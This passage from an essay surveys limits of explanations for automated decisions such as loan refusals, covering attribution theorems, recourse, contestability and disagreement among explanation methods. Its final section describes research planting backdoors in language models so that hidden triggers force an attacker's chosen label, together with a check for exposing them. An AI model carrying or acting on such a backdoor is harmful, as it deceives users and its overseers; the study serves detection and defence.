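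Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) study that kind of question in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. A feature attribution method, such as SHAP, gives each input a number. Suppose the applicant uses the number for debt, with any rule she likes, to decide whether a small increase in debt would raise or lower her score. Bilodeau and colleagues measure the rule's worst-case accuracy separately for models whose score would rise and models whose score would fall. A coin toss is right 50 per cent of the time for both groups, while always answering "rises" is right 100 per cent of the time for the first and never for the second.

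The paper proves that, for a broad class of attribution methods, the two rates can never add up to more than 100 per cent, so no rule is guaranteed to beat guessing. The class includes every method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its numbers add up to the difference between the model's output for the person and a baseline, such as the average output. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input gets the number it would get from its own function alone. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the gradients along a straight path from a baseline case to the person's.

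The bank's sum, where the share for debt was minus 8, shows why. Suppose half of all applicants have debts below £9,000 or above £15,000, and the bank changes its model so that these people score 32 points less on average. The average score across all applicants falls by 16 points, so the applicant's share for debt becomes plus 8. Yet the model gives the same scores as before to anyone with debts near hers, and each extra £1,000 of debt still lowers her score by two points. With a different change to the scores of people whose debts are far from hers, the bank could have produced any other share.

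The theorem assumes that the input varies continuously around the person's value and that some of the baseline population lies outside the range she is asking about. It also assumes that the possible models include ones that behave in either of the two ways near her and follow a few straight pieces elsewhere, as neural networks of moderate size can. SHAP does reveal the direction for a weighted sum, because the sum's behaviour far from her value determines its behaviour nearby.

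However, *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to single inputs cannot represent some functions of one group of correlated inputs, even very simple ones. It proposes attributions to whole groups instead.

The theorem also still applies to SHAP when the model's rate of change is limited. Gradients do better on this question. Bilodeau and colleagues show that they reveal whether an input matters if the change is small enough, which in the wiggly model means a few pounds.

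A worst case may be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages. For one family of simple curves with a randomly drawn coefficient, the sign of any complete and linear attribution is wrong between a quarter and half of the time. They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three of images. For 20 cases per dataset, they tested whether each method could be used to predict if raising an input would increase the output more than lowering it, and if the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, perhaps because the networks had learned nearly linear relationships there, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

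Their alternative is to query the model directly. Suppose the output changes by no more than one unit per unit of input, and we want to know whether it changes by at least 0.01 when a single input rises by up to 0.05. By their formula, five randomly placed queries will detect such an effect about 92 per cent of the time. They calculate that a detection rate above 90 per cent takes roughly 20,000 queries when ten inputs vary together. This method also depends on a known limit on the rate of change, since otherwise the queries could miss a change that occurs between the tested points.

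### Opposite advice for similar people

Honest explanations also have a limitation that does not come from missing information. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, consider two properties that people might expect of advice about how to get a better outcome. The advice should provide recourse, meaning that it points towards a change that the person can manage and that achieves their goal, if such a change exists. It should also be robust, meaning that similar people get similar advice.

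Fokkema and colleagues give the example of a website that accepts a profile picture only if the person and the background differ enough in brightness. The easiest way to fix a rejected picture is to darken the background if it is slightly darker than the person and lighten it if it is slightly lighter. Advice that changes gradually from "darken" to "lighten" must pass through a point where it recommends neither, and somebody with a picture at that point gets no help even though either change would work. Fokkema and colleagues tried LIME, SHAP and two gradient methods on a rejected picture of this kind, and all four produced a uniform map that gave no usable advice.

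"Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust" proves that, for any goal that depends only on the model's output before and after the change, there is a continuous model for which no attribution method can both provide recourse and be robust. The assumptions are mild. The goal must be achievable from some outputs that do not already meet it, and there must be a straight line of possible cases longer than the distance a person can move.

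Counterfactuals that give the nearest case achieving the goal always provide recourse, so for some models they cannot be robust. The nearest approved cases for two nearly identical applicants may lie in opposite directions. An outsider who finds that a bank gave two such applicants contradictory advice therefore cannot conclude that either explanation was false.

The conflict does not arise for the bank's weighted sum. Any mixture of two approved cases is also approved, so each refused applicant has exactly one nearest approved case, which shifts gradually as her data change. Fokkema and colleagues show that this condition is sufficient to avoid the conflict, but they consider it very restrictive. For other models, they suggest giving people a set of options instead of a single direction. For the profile picture, the website could recommend either a darker or a lighter background.

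### How far the results reach

The definition of informative requires certainty, which makes it a harsh standard for imperfect anchors. If ten random people meet the conditions of an anchor with 98 per cent precision, the chance that all ten are exceptions is 0.02 to the power of ten, or about one in 10¹⁷. Günther and colleagues still count this as a possibility that the anchor has failed to exclude. Anyone willing to rely on a very high probability learns a great deal from such an anchor. A gradient or a weak counterfactual cannot be defended in the same way, because neither includes a figure for the share of other people it applies to.

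Günther and colleagues leave a probabilistic version of their framework to future work. Karakaya and Ercetin (2026), in *The Query Channel*, move toward this for methods such as LIME and one version of SHAP, which query the model on randomly altered inputs. They treat the queries as a noisy communication channel and estimate how many are needed to identify the important features. For some numbers of queries, a reliable explanation is possible in principle, but the standard fitting procedures fail to find it.

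The results also concern classes of models that include many no bank would build. A bank's actual model may be well behaved, but the applicant cannot tell this from the explanation, because a badly behaved model could have produced the same one. How much this matters depends on her reasons for thinking that the model is simple, and if she has none, she has to trust that the bank has behaved well.

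The positive results can be weak too. Every tree in use has a finite depth, so its explanations are informative if the recipient knows a limit on that depth and considers a large enough sample. But a tree of depth 20 can have 1,048,576 end points, and a weak counterfactual constrains only one of them. An applicant who knows only that the bank's tree is no deeper than 20 cannot rule out any pattern of decisions for a random sample of a million other people. If the limit is three, the tree has at most eight end points, and the counterfactual starts to exclude patterns once the sample contains seven people.

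Günther and colleagues restrict their claims to tabular data and leave text and language models to future work. They also regard informativeness as a minimum requirement. An explanation meets it by narrowing down how the model could behave in a tiny area around the applicant, even if that area contains almost nobody.

### What the bank would have to add

The bank knows its own model, so it can supply the information missing from the letter. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) proposes that providers state where each explanation holds and which conclusions it does not support. Its example uses a decision tree trained on German credit records. The card advises a refused applicant with no savings to save 100 Deutschmarks, and adds that this will work as long as she has more than that amount and does not open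 a current account. It also states that her housing and other loans make no difference, but that changing jobs or a change in her number of dependants might affect the outcome.

For a single tree, this information is easy to compute. The suggested case falls in one of the tree's compartments, and the cuts that lead to it give the range of each input within which the tree approves everyone. Günther and colleagues prove that a counterfactual with such a region around it is informative for any continuous model. A guarantee that more savings can never hurt an applicant does not by itself make a counterfactual informative, because it covers only people who match the suggested case exactly in every other input.

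The bank would need to change its letter slightly to give this guarantee. Debts of £9,000 would give the applicant exactly 50 points, so any drop in income would undo the approval. If the bank suggested £8,000 instead, she would have two points to spare. The bank could then truthfully add that it approves everyone with an income of at least £29,500, debts of at most £8,500 and at least three years and nine months in work, since anyone who meets these conditions scores at least 50. The applicant would know how much her circumstances can change while she pays off the debt, and something about how the bank treats other people.

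The bank could instead state that its score changes by at most three points per unit of distance, again counting £1,000 and one year as equal. If the letter suggested debts of £6,000 and gave the score for that case, which is 56, the six-point margin would guarantee approval for everyone within two units of it. The original suggestion of £9,000 has no margin, so the guarantee would cover only applicants who match that case exactly.

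To support a forecast, a gradient needs a limit on how quickly the slope can change. If the slope changes by at most β per unit of distance, the score after a move of length t differs from the straight-line forecast by at most βt²/2. With β = 0.2, the forecast for £3,000 less debt is 50 points, give or take 0.9, so the applicant might still fall short. For £4,000 less debt, it is 52, give or take 1.6, which is enough. The wiggly model has a β of 900, so a bank that had to disclose β would reveal that its gradient was useless.

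For SHAP, the bank could state how much the shares vary among similar applicants. For people within £1,000 of the applicant's income, £1,000 of her debts and one year of her time in work, the three shares differ from hers by at most one, two and two points. Their scores must therefore lie between 39 and 49, so the bank refuses all of them. This makes the explanation informative, but it still need not show whether raising an input would raise or lower the score. In a model of heart disease that Günther and colleagues examined, the SHAP values for age rose with age among patients similar to one man, yet the model's predicted risk for him fell when they raised only his age. Their card for SHAP therefore also plots how far the output can move as each input varies, so that the doctor can see when the shares are misleading.

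How hard it is to prove such statements depends on the model. According to *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026), it is feasible to calculate how stable an explanation is for additive models and collections of trees, but not to calculate exact limits on the rate of change of large neural networks. The paper proposes averaging the explanation over random variations of the input, which guarantees a limit for the averaged version. A bank could also choose a network with a built-in limit. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) reviews ten years of work on such networks, for which certifying that an output is stable takes only as long as computing the output once. *FAME* (2026) looks for the neural-network equivalent of a perfect anchor, a set of inputs that guarantees the output and from which none can be dropped. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*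 still lists as an open question whether a provider can certify that an attribution changes only by a limited amount.

These additions also make a false explanation easier to expose. Only an applicant with exactly the right income, debts and years in work could contradict the original letter. The improved letter would be false if the bank had refused anyone in the region it describes, such as a person with an income of £31,000, debts of £7,000 and five years in work.

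## Whether an explanation gives a person grounds to overturn a decision

Suppose the applicant has the improved letter and knows it is all true. She can use it to plan, by paying off some debt and applying again. For years, the legal and technical literature was vague about whether the letter could also help her get the original refusal reversed.

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, separate three purposes an explanation might serve: recourse, contesting and justification. A person seeking recourse wants a different decision in future and treats the past one as sound. A person contesting a decision suspects it was wrong and wants it changed. Justification concerns whether a bank should use the model on anyone at all. The bank and its experts have to justify the model, largely from its overall record, whereas a person who contests a decision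 has to find the error herself, often against the bank's interests.

Huang and Grote also distinguish evidence strong enough to trigger a review of a decision from evidence strong enough to overturn it. They ask only whether explanations can meet the lower standard for a review, whereas Freiesleben and colleagues ask whether explanations can meet the higher standard for overturning the decision.

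### Errors somewhere nearby

Freiesleben and colleagues rank complaints about a loan decision by how strongly they support reversing it. The strongest is that the bank refused an applicant who would have repaid, and the next is that it refused an applicant whose true data warranted approval. A much weaker complaint is that the model makes a wrong decision about someone with similar data. The weakest is that the model's probability estimate is inaccurate for someone similar, which may not affect any decision. Neither of the two weaker complaints establishes that the bank was wrong about the applicant.

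An explanation reveals an error only to someone who has an idea of how a sound model would behave. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, call intuition the bridge between a description of a model and a judgement of it. They cite a model of pneumonia patients that associated asthma with a lower risk of death. Anyone with some medical knowledge could see that this was wrong. Asthmatic patients in the records had done better because they went to hospital earlier and got more intensive treatment. Freiesleben and colleagues ask what a person can conclude when a model conflicts with her intuition and her intuition is correct.

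A decision tree trained on German credit records refused an applicant a loan of 1,344 Deutschmarks but would have approved one of 1,382. If both requests deserve the same answer, the tree is wrong about one of them. The mistake may be refusing the smaller loan, as the applicant would like to conclude, or approving the larger one.

A person can find a real error in a model that does not help her own case. Suppose applicants' true chances of repaying range from 0 to 1, and a lender wants to approve everyone with a chance of at least 0.5, but its model approves people between 0.25 and 0.75. The model refuses an applicant at 0.2 and approves one at 0.26. Both should be refused, so the error is the approval, and correcting it would not change the decision for the applicant at 0.2.

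Even a perfect rule separates nearly identical people at its cut-off, so a very close counterfactual is not by itself a sign of error. The German applicant has a further reason for suspicion, because asking for more money should not make approval more likely. LIME's positive weight on the size of the loan shows the same oddity. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that if this intuition is right and LIME's line fits closely enough, the model's probability estimate must be wrong somewhere nearby. Every decision nearby may still be right. In the simple model, the estimate falls from 0.8 to 0.7 as the true chance rises from 0.6 to 0.65, but both applicants are rightly approved.

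An anchor can conflict with the belief that certain facts are enough for approval. A second, simpler tree refused all 83 applicants in its training data who had a certain current-account status and wanted a loan for more than 31.5 months. Ten of them had good savings. If good savings should be enough to approve a long loan, the tree misjudged those ten, but this does not help an applicant who meets the anchor's conditions and has no savings. An applicant with good savings can argue that her refusal was wrong, but the anchor adds nothing to her case because she could have argued this from the refusal alone.

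The letter about the £3,000 of debt fits common sense, since more income, less debt and longer employment always help in the bank's sum. The bank might still give far too little weight to years in work, and a true explanation of the refusal would give the applicant no reason to suspect it. Many refusals are probably more like hers than like the German one, which Freiesleben and colleagues picked because it had the closest counterfactual of all the refusals.

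The German tree's overall record gives a stronger reason to doubt its refusals than the strange counterfactual does. The tree classified 68 per cent of the test set correctly, while approving everybody would have been correct for 70 per cent. Its error rates imply that 37 of the 70 people it refused in the test set were good risks. These results are a strong reason to stop using the tree, but they do not show which 37 people should have got their loans.

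The asthma discovery had the same limitation, since it showed that the model had learned a bad rule but not which patients it had misjudged. Selbst and Barocas are mainly interested in whether the basis of decisions is justifiable, and explanations remain useful for that. Freiesleben and colleagues refute the further assumption that a person can use a suspicious explanation to get the decision about her reversed.

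Selbst and Barocas also have doubts about intuition. It works well on patterns that are obviously right or wrong, but machine learning is valuable partly because it finds patterns that nobody would have guessed. If the pneumonia model had relied on skin cancer instead of asthma, a doctor could not have told whether that was a mistake. People are also good at inventing reasons. In a well-known example, LIME revealed that an image classifier was telling wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, and it is easy to explain why wolves would appear in snow. While writing their article, Selbst and Barocas disagreed about which animal had been in the snow, and concluded that the explanation would have been just as convincing for huskies.

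They would rather have developers document why the model has its rules. A lender might have built its model to minimize defaults, maximize profit or reach people other lenders overlook. Such records would help a regulator judge the lender's policy, but an applicant could rarely use them to find out whether the lender had made a mistake about her.

### Wrong data

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that should lead a bank, by its own standards, to reverse a decision. The most straightforward is proof that the bank used incorrect data. If an applicant shows that she owes £9,000 instead of £12,000, and the model approves her at £9,000, the bank has to either change its decision or reject its own model.

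Wachter and colleagues' argument that counterfactuals help people contest decisions depends on cases where the data is inaccurate or missing. A right to correct one's data is hard to use if an organization holds tens of thousands of items and does not disclose which ones affected the decision. A counterfactual identifies at least one that did. Selbst and Barocas point out that inaccurate or missing data is the only example Wachter and colleagues give of a counterfactual helping someone contest a decision.

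This example is a partial exception to the claim that explanations reveal only nearby errors. Suppose the bank had written, "You would have got the loan if your debts had been £9,000." The applicant knows that she owes £9,000, so this sentence would show her both that the bank had the wrong figure and that correcting it would reverse the refusal. She would then only have to prove the true figure. The bank's actual letter mentioned only a reduction of £3,000, from which she might have concluded that she had to get her debts down to £6,000.

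An applicant also needs luck to discover an error through a counterfactual explanation. Huang and Grote make this objection using the example of a mortgage applicant called Aisha. If the bank had chosen to tell her that an income of £36,000 would have been enough, which is equally true, she would have had no reason to question its record of her debts. Errors can occur in any part of a file, so nobody can choose in advance the counterfactual that will expose one. It is easier and more reliable to show people their records and ask whether they are correct.

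Explanations would then help people decide which errors are worth pursuing. The applicant was six points short, so correcting an error of £6,000 in her income, £3,000 in her debts or three years in her employment record would have changed the result. Smaller errors can also add up. If the bank had recorded £2,000 too little income and £2,000 too much debt, correcting both would take her to exactly 50.

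The result of rerunning the model with the corrected value is the evidence that an affected person is most likely to be able to get, because the bank already has the file and one rerun takes little effort. Proving the true value may be harder. A statement from the previous lender would show that a loan was repaid, but someone whose file contains the court record of a stranger with the same name has to prove that the record is not hers.

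### Facts the model left out

A decision can also be wrong because the model had no input for an important fact. A human decision-maker can consider such facts when they come up. Freiesleben and colleagues give the example of a professor who accuses a student of cheating and then considers the drafts and version history she produces. They argue that people should be able to submit such evidence against automated decisions too. Our applicant might have a signed contract for a better-paid job. She does not need an explanation to obtain this evidence, but no model can calculate how much it should count, so she has to persuade a person at the bank.

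Freiesleben and colleagues defend a duty to consider such evidence with a theorem that adding information never increases the expected number of wrong decisions if predictions make the best possible use of the information available. The proof holds if the lender approves everyone who is more likely than not to repay, but not for every cut-off. Suppose a lender requires an 80 per cent chance of repayment, and all its applicants appear to have an 85 per cent chance. It approves them all and is wrong about 15 in 100. New evidence then shows that half have a 95 per cent chance and half have a 75 per cent chance. The lender now refuses the second half, most of whom would have repaid, and is wrong about 40 in 100. For any cut-off, extra information cannot increase the expected cost of errors if bad loans and wrongful refusals are weighted as the cut-off implies. An 80 per cent cut-off implies that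 a bad loan counts four times as much as a wrongful refusal.

Another practical problem is that applicants choose which evidence to send. An applicant will send the bank her new contract but not a warning that she may lose her job. A lender that knows this has reason to discount what it receives. It should still read the evidence, but it cannot tell from a theorem about averages when to change its decision.

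### Equally good models that disagree

The remaining kind of evidence is predictive multiplicity, which occurs when equally accurate models give different decisions for the same person. Developers make many choices that the data do not settle, including the random numbers used to start training. Suppose the bank trained its model 100 times, varying only such choices, and 70 of the models refused the applicant while 30 approved her. If her data warrant refusal, 30 models are wrong about her, and if they warrant approval, 70 are, so a model trained this way had at least a 30 per cent chance of being wrong about her.

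Freiesleben and colleagues prove this in general. If her recorded data are correct and the bank has no good reason to prefer the model it used, the probability of an error is at least the smaller of the two shares. This lower bound cannot exceed one half.

The 30 per cent describes the procedure before anyone knows which model the bank will end up with. It is not the chance that the refusal she received is wrong. If her data warrant a refusal, the models that approve her are mistaken and the bank's model is right. Even when the models agree, the decision can be wrong, because models trained on the same data can share the same faults.

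The disagreement shows that her refusal depended partly on choices for which the bank had no evidence. That is a good reason for a person to look at the case again, and some people would consider it unfair in itself. But it is much weaker proof that the bank misjudged her than an error in her file would be.

The applicant cannot produce this evidence herself, since she has neither the training data nor the bank's methods, but the bank can. In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) argue that retraining a model with different settings is a simple way to measure how much the resulting models' predictions conflict for each person. They recommend giving this information to the organizations that use a system, so that staff know which outputs are unreliable, but they do not propose giving it to the people the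 system assesses. If the bank did share the figure with the applicant, she would have to trust that the bank had not selected models whose predictions matched. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore want the models drawn at random, without regard to her data.

The law may not help her much once she has the figure. *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (Ganesh, Daldaban and colleagues, 2024) found a gap between Canadian anti-discrimination law and the effects of choosing a model arbitrarily.

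### Discrimination

Freiesleben and colleagues set aside complaints that a policy is unethical, but a single counterfactual can be most powerful in supporting them. Suppose the bank with a higher pass mark for applicants born abroad refuses a woman a loan, and she learns that she would have got it had she been born in the country. She would then have evidence about her own refusal, not a neighbour's. She would not need to show that she was likely to repay, because her complaint is that her birthplace made a difference.

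Huang and Grote argue that such a counterfactual should count even if another one involves a smaller change. They also show that it is sometimes only part of the case for overturning a decision. Kyle Behm, who has bipolar disorder, failed to get low-skill service jobs after taking personality tests. He would have needed to show that a better test result would have got him an interview, that his illness had affected the result, and that his illness was irrelevant to the work. He had reports from previous jobs to support the last point, but another candidate with the same counterfactual might have none.

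Employers and lenders have little incentive to volunteer counterfactuals like these. One or two showing that the decision would stay the same if a characteristic changed would not rule out discrimination. If an employer's model favours only white men, a black woman would still be denied an interview after changing just her race or just her sex in the application. With five characteristics, and one alternative for each, there are 31 combinations to check, and with ten there are 1,023. A model can also discriminate by using a substitute for ethnicity, such as postcode, in which case changing the applicant's recorded ethnicity would have no effect.

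A counterfactual can help in a different way when a model relies on a pattern that is sound in general but does not fit the person. Huang and Grote imagine a vegan, Yaojun, who is predicted to have a high risk of chronic fatigue. The counterfactual is that his predicted risk would not be high if he ate meat. Vegans are more likely to lack iron, but Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder whose patients tend to have too much of it. The counterfactual shows him that his thalassaemia is the fact to bring up. That fact would not settle the matter, since thalassaemia can also cause fatigue, but it would justify a review. However, he has to know a good deal of medicine to notice the problem.

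### Letting people ask their own questions

Huang and Grote conclude that no procedure can pick the one counterfactual that a person needs, and propose letting people run a limited number of their own test cases through the model. The applicant could ask what would have happened with a different birthplace, or with her debts corrected to £9,000. The bank would no longer control which counterfactuals she saw, and she could use knowledge about herself that the bank doesn't have.

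The number of questions has to be limited because the answers reveal information about the model, and possibly about the people in its training data. If the bank's answers included scores, the applicant could work out all the model's weights with three questions, one for each input. With a limited number of questions, she would have to choose between testing her strongest suspicion first and spreading her questions over several possibilities.

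Many people would not know what to ask. Huang and Grote compare them to a patient with a headache who knows everything about his own life except which part is relevant. They suggest case workers who know the law, the field and earlier disputes. Such a case worker could, for example, have advised Behm to ask about the personality test. They accept that this would be expensive, although low cost was one of the main attractions of counterfactuals.

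Wachter and colleagues had already suggested an interface through which individuals or auditors could request counterfactuals. They noted that the interface would need access to the model that made the original decision, so the bank would have to keep old versions. They also conceded that counterfactuals do not provide the statistical evidence needed to assess a model for racial bias. Their proposal is therefore best suited to investigating one person's case, particularly if she can choose the questions and see her file.

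How useful the answers are also depends on the kind of review the bank offers. Wachter and colleagues point out that if an employee decides the case again without the model, an explanation of the model's prediction makes no practical difference. If the bank corrects the data and reruns the model, the same explanation may determine the outcome. Stewart lists other reasons a challenge backed by good evidence can fail: there may be nowhere to appeal, the reviewers may have no clear standards, or a credit bureau may admit its error but leave the record unchanged.

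## Experiments on models: how far explanations of one prediction can differ

Bordt and colleagues argue that every common method of explaining single decisions gives the provider the kind of control a bank has when it chooses which counterfactual an applicant sees. They tested how much an explanation changes when the provider makes different but defensible choices.

Their argument starts from a conflict of interest: a bank that refuses a loan benefits from an explanation that gives the applicant no grounds for a challenge. In long-term dealings between people, someone who keeps giving bad reasons loses credibility, but an applicant usually gets only one letter from the bank, so the bank risks little by giving an unhelpful explanation. It can do this without lying, because it can choose the explanation method, the method's settings, the model and the data the applicant is compared with.

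### Four choices

Bordt and colleagues trained a model to predict income level from 12 inputs in the Adult data. The model was right for 87 per cent of the test cases. They then explained its prediction for one person using four methods. SHAP attributed much of the prediction to the person's age, while DiCE, a method based on counterfactuals, gave the most weight to capital gains.

A single method can also offer many explanations to choose from. On the German credit records, which have 20 inputs, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person. The choice of settings, such as the size of the area LIME covers or the measure of distance for counterfactuals, adds further options, though for this point they relied mainly on earlier research.

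One experiment compared the explanations of two models trained on records of diabetes patients: a linear regression and a random forest, which averages many decision trees. The models were about equally accurate (71 and 74 per cent) and agreed on 94 per cent of predictions, but their SHAP explanations could differ even when they made the same prediction for a patient. On the German records, fewer than half of one typical applicant's counterfactuals for a tree-based model also worked for a logistic regression of similar accuracy. On breast cancer data, many counterfactuals for a linear model changed only one input, but none for a random forest did.

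In another experiment, researchers trained one breast cancer model on real diagnoses and another on random ones. The first was right 96 per cent of the time and the second 36 per cent, but their SHAP explanations were hard to tell apart. An auditor would have learned more from a simple accuracy test.

In an artificial example with two population groups, changing the comparison data so that a person was compared only with her own group, instead of with everybody, moved almost all of the SHAP attribution from one input to another.

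Much of this evidence is charts for individual people, with more examples from the first six cases in each test set. It shows that large differences arise without special effort, but not how common they are.

### Why conflicting explanations can all be correct

Explanations can disagree in the same way even for the bank's simple scoring formula. Years in work seem to matter more than income in the gradient, where their weight is 2 and income's is 1, but less in SHAP, where their share is −4 and income's is −6. The two methods differ because the gradient measures how much the applicant's score would change if each input changed, while SHAP divides her 18-point shortfall from the average among the inputs.

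Suppose the bank instead compares her with applicants in her own profession, who on average earn £40,000, owe £12,000 and have five years in work. Their average score is 56, so she is 12 points below it. Her SHAP values become minus 10 for income, zero for debt and minus 2 for work. Debt, which had the largest share in the original explanation, now has none, although the model and the refusal are the same. It is still true that she would have got the loan with £3,000 less debt.

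An auditor who repeated either calculation would get the bank's numbers. But the zero means only that the applicant's debt is typical of her profession, and she would be mistaken to conclude from it that her debt had no effect on the refusal.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* traces many such conflicts to choices that users rarely see, such as the point of comparison. On this view, it rarely makes sense to ask which of two attributions is correct. The survey proposes a ten-item checklist for reporting the choices behind each attribution. If the bank followed it, the applicant could find out which question the bank was answering with her numbers, but not which other questions it had considered and dropped.

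Bordt and colleagues argue that a complicated model has no single true reason for an output. Researchers can rule out explanation methods that are plainly unreasonable, such as those whose results do not depend on the model, but they cannot prove that one of two sensible methods is the right one. Similarly, there may be no right way to sort objects into groups. The real cause may also be missing from the data. If a medical model's data include a patient's age but not that he smokes, an explanation can attribute his illness only to age.

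They conclude that local explanations are trivial or harmful when the parties' interests conflict. They argue that an examiner who can query the model should ignore the explanations and test its decisions directly, and that a society that wants to give providers no discretion should require simpler models. The conclusion is most convincing for attributions, because these depend on which question is chosen. But if the bank states that it approves everyone within certain ranges of income, debt and time in work, that statement is true or false regardless of the method that produced it, although the bank can still choose which true statement to send.

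### How often methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, measured disagreement more systematically. They first interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work, 21 of whom had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. The data scientists cared about which inputs ranked highest, their order and their signs, but hardly any compared the numbers themselves, since different methods use different scales.

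Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures of agreement. They compared LIME, SHAP and four gradient-based methods on four datasets, two of them tabular, one of news texts and one of images. For methods that rely on random sampling, they used enough samples for the results to stabilize, so chance should account for little of the disagreement.

One tabular dataset has only seven inputs and covers 4,937 defendants whom COMPAS, a US tool for predicting reoffending, had rated as high or low risk. Even so, for 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two rankings of the inputs were negatively correlated for several defendants, so inputs near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other. Disagreement was generally stronger on the German credit records, which have more inputs, and at least as strong for neural networks as for logistic regression.

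For news texts, one experiment compared the 11 words that each explanation method ranked highest. Most pairs of methods put fewer than a tenth of these words in the same position. For images, agreement depended on whether the methods scored patches of the picture or individual pixels. LIME and SHAP, which scored patches, had a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. Two gradient-based methods that scored pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

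Some methods agreed consistently, including plain gradients and a version that averages gradients over slightly altered inputs. This fits the view that methods disagree largely because they measure different things, but it doesn't help a practitioner choose between them. When Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners conflicting explanations, in 86 per cent of responses the practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they had no way to decide.

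### Running the same method twice

Explanations can change even if the provider keeps the method, settings and model the same. SHAP software often compares a person with a random sample of other people, and a different sample may give a different result. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) explained each prediction five times, usually comparing the person with 100 randomly chosen people. In their opening example, from the German credit data, one run attributed a confident prediction against an applicant mainly to the loan amount, existing credit lines and the length of the loan. Another run ranked savings, current account status and credit history as the top three factors.

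How often this happens depends on the data. With one type of neural network, the input that usually ranked highest for a person did so in about 96 per cent of runs on the German credit and diabetes data. On Give Me Some Credit, a set of 45,000 borrowers' records, it did so in only 70 per cent of runs, and the top-ranked input differed between two runs for the same borrower 43 per cent of the time. Many inputs had such similar values that small numerical changes were enough to reorder them. Explanations could be unstable even when the prediction was confident.

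A provider could replace the random sample with a set of summary cases. This made the explanations much more stable, but on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, the top three inputs differed from those computed with all the training data in at least 78 per cent of comparisons. Stable explanations can therefore consistently differ from those computed with the full data.

These results make it harder for an auditor to tell whether an explanation is genuine. If an auditor with full access reruns the bank's software and gets a different explanation from the one in the bank's letter, the bank may have invented the original or may have used a different sample. For the auditor to tell which, the bank would need to keep a record of the sample it used, or fix the method and its settings in advance, which cryptographic commitments can enforce.

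Some changes matter much less. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) took a random forest trained on the Adult data and rounded people's ages to the middle of a range before passing them to the model. Patel explained predictions for 120 people and, unlike many earlier researchers, compared each change with the variation from rerunning the method. The SHAP value for age changed by more than that variation in all six versions of the test, but the LIME value did so in only two. In every version, the typical person's top three inputs stayed the same. An applicant could therefore rely on such an explanation more to learn the main factors than to learn exactly how much her age counted.

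### Different models, same decision

Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, extended the comparison between models to 24 datasets, training four tree-based models and a logistic regression on each. The study kept only the cases on which all five models made the same prediction. The rank correlation between two models' SHAP explanations was below 0.5 in 35 per cent of 93,510 comparisons. It averaged 0.68 between two tree-based models and 0.42 between a tree-based model and logistic regression.

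On the Adult data, the explanations for a tree-based model and a logistic regression differed in at least one of the top three inputs for 199 of 200 people. The tree-based model's explanations usually emphasized marital status, relationship and occupation, while the logistic regression's emphasized education, sex and age. An auditor looking for sex discrimination might investigate one model and pass the other, even though both made the same predictions for these people.

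Thackshanaramana attributes the gap to the type of model, but some of it may come from the software, because the study used one version of SHAP for trees and another for logistic regression. When the study used LIME to explain both types of model on five datasets, the gap fell from 0.26 to 0.08. Thackshanaramana suggests that this is because LIME fits a straight line to every model. In a further test, two copies of XGBoost, a tree-based model, always had identical explanations when trained with different random seeds, but this is weak evidence because XGBoost makes no random choices under its default settings.

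Explanations of two models can also differ for good reason. One model may use sex where the other uses marital status, even if they make the same prediction for a particular person. Each explanation may then be an accurate account of its own model, but it would be a mistake to treat either as the only reason consistent with the data. A bank that tells an applicant she was refused because of her age is describing the model it chose, and an equally accurate model might have refused her on other grounds.

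### What providers could do and what they do

Experiments since 2019 have shown that a provider can give harmless-looking explanations for an unfair model's predictions. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, for example, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) greatly reduced the apparent importance of age with little effect on the model's predictions.

None of this research measures how often providers mislead people. The researchers chose the models and settings, worked mostly with a few public datasets, and had no refusals of their own to defend. If two runs disagree 43 per cent of the time, a provider often has a choice of explanations, but might not take advantage of it. The experiments on models also do not show whether recipients would notice a misleading explanation.

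Collecting real letters would not be enough to find out whether banks select their explanations, because a bank that tries twenty alternatives and picks the most convenient may send exactly the same letter as a bank that uses the default settings. A record of the explanations that a provider computed and discarded would be better evidence, but outsiders rarely have one.

### Reasons written by language models

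A language model that classifies texts can also write a reason for each decision, without a separate explanation algorithm. The reason may be plausible without describing what caused the decision. Liu and Zou (2026) asked in *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* whether such reasons can still help expose a model that somebody has tampered with.

Liu and Zou studied backdoors, which make a model give an attacker's chosen answer whenever a text contains a hidden trigger. The model behaves normally otherwise, so ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal the backdoor. They put four kinds of backdoor into two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, both small by 2026 standards. The models performed five tasks, two on film reviews and one each on question types, toxic comments and news topics. The backdoors worked on at least 98.7 per cent of texts with a trigger.

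Their check, called Groundedness Drift, prompts the model for a label and a short reason, then measures how much of the reason's wording comes from the text. A tampered model might label "a dull, overlong film" as positive and give the reason that the reviewer enjoyed the acting, although the review mentions neither enjoyment nor acting. The check flags reasons whose overlap with the text is unusually low compared with the reasons the model gave for 256 texts known to be clean. It doesn't require access to the model's parameters or knowledge of the trigger.

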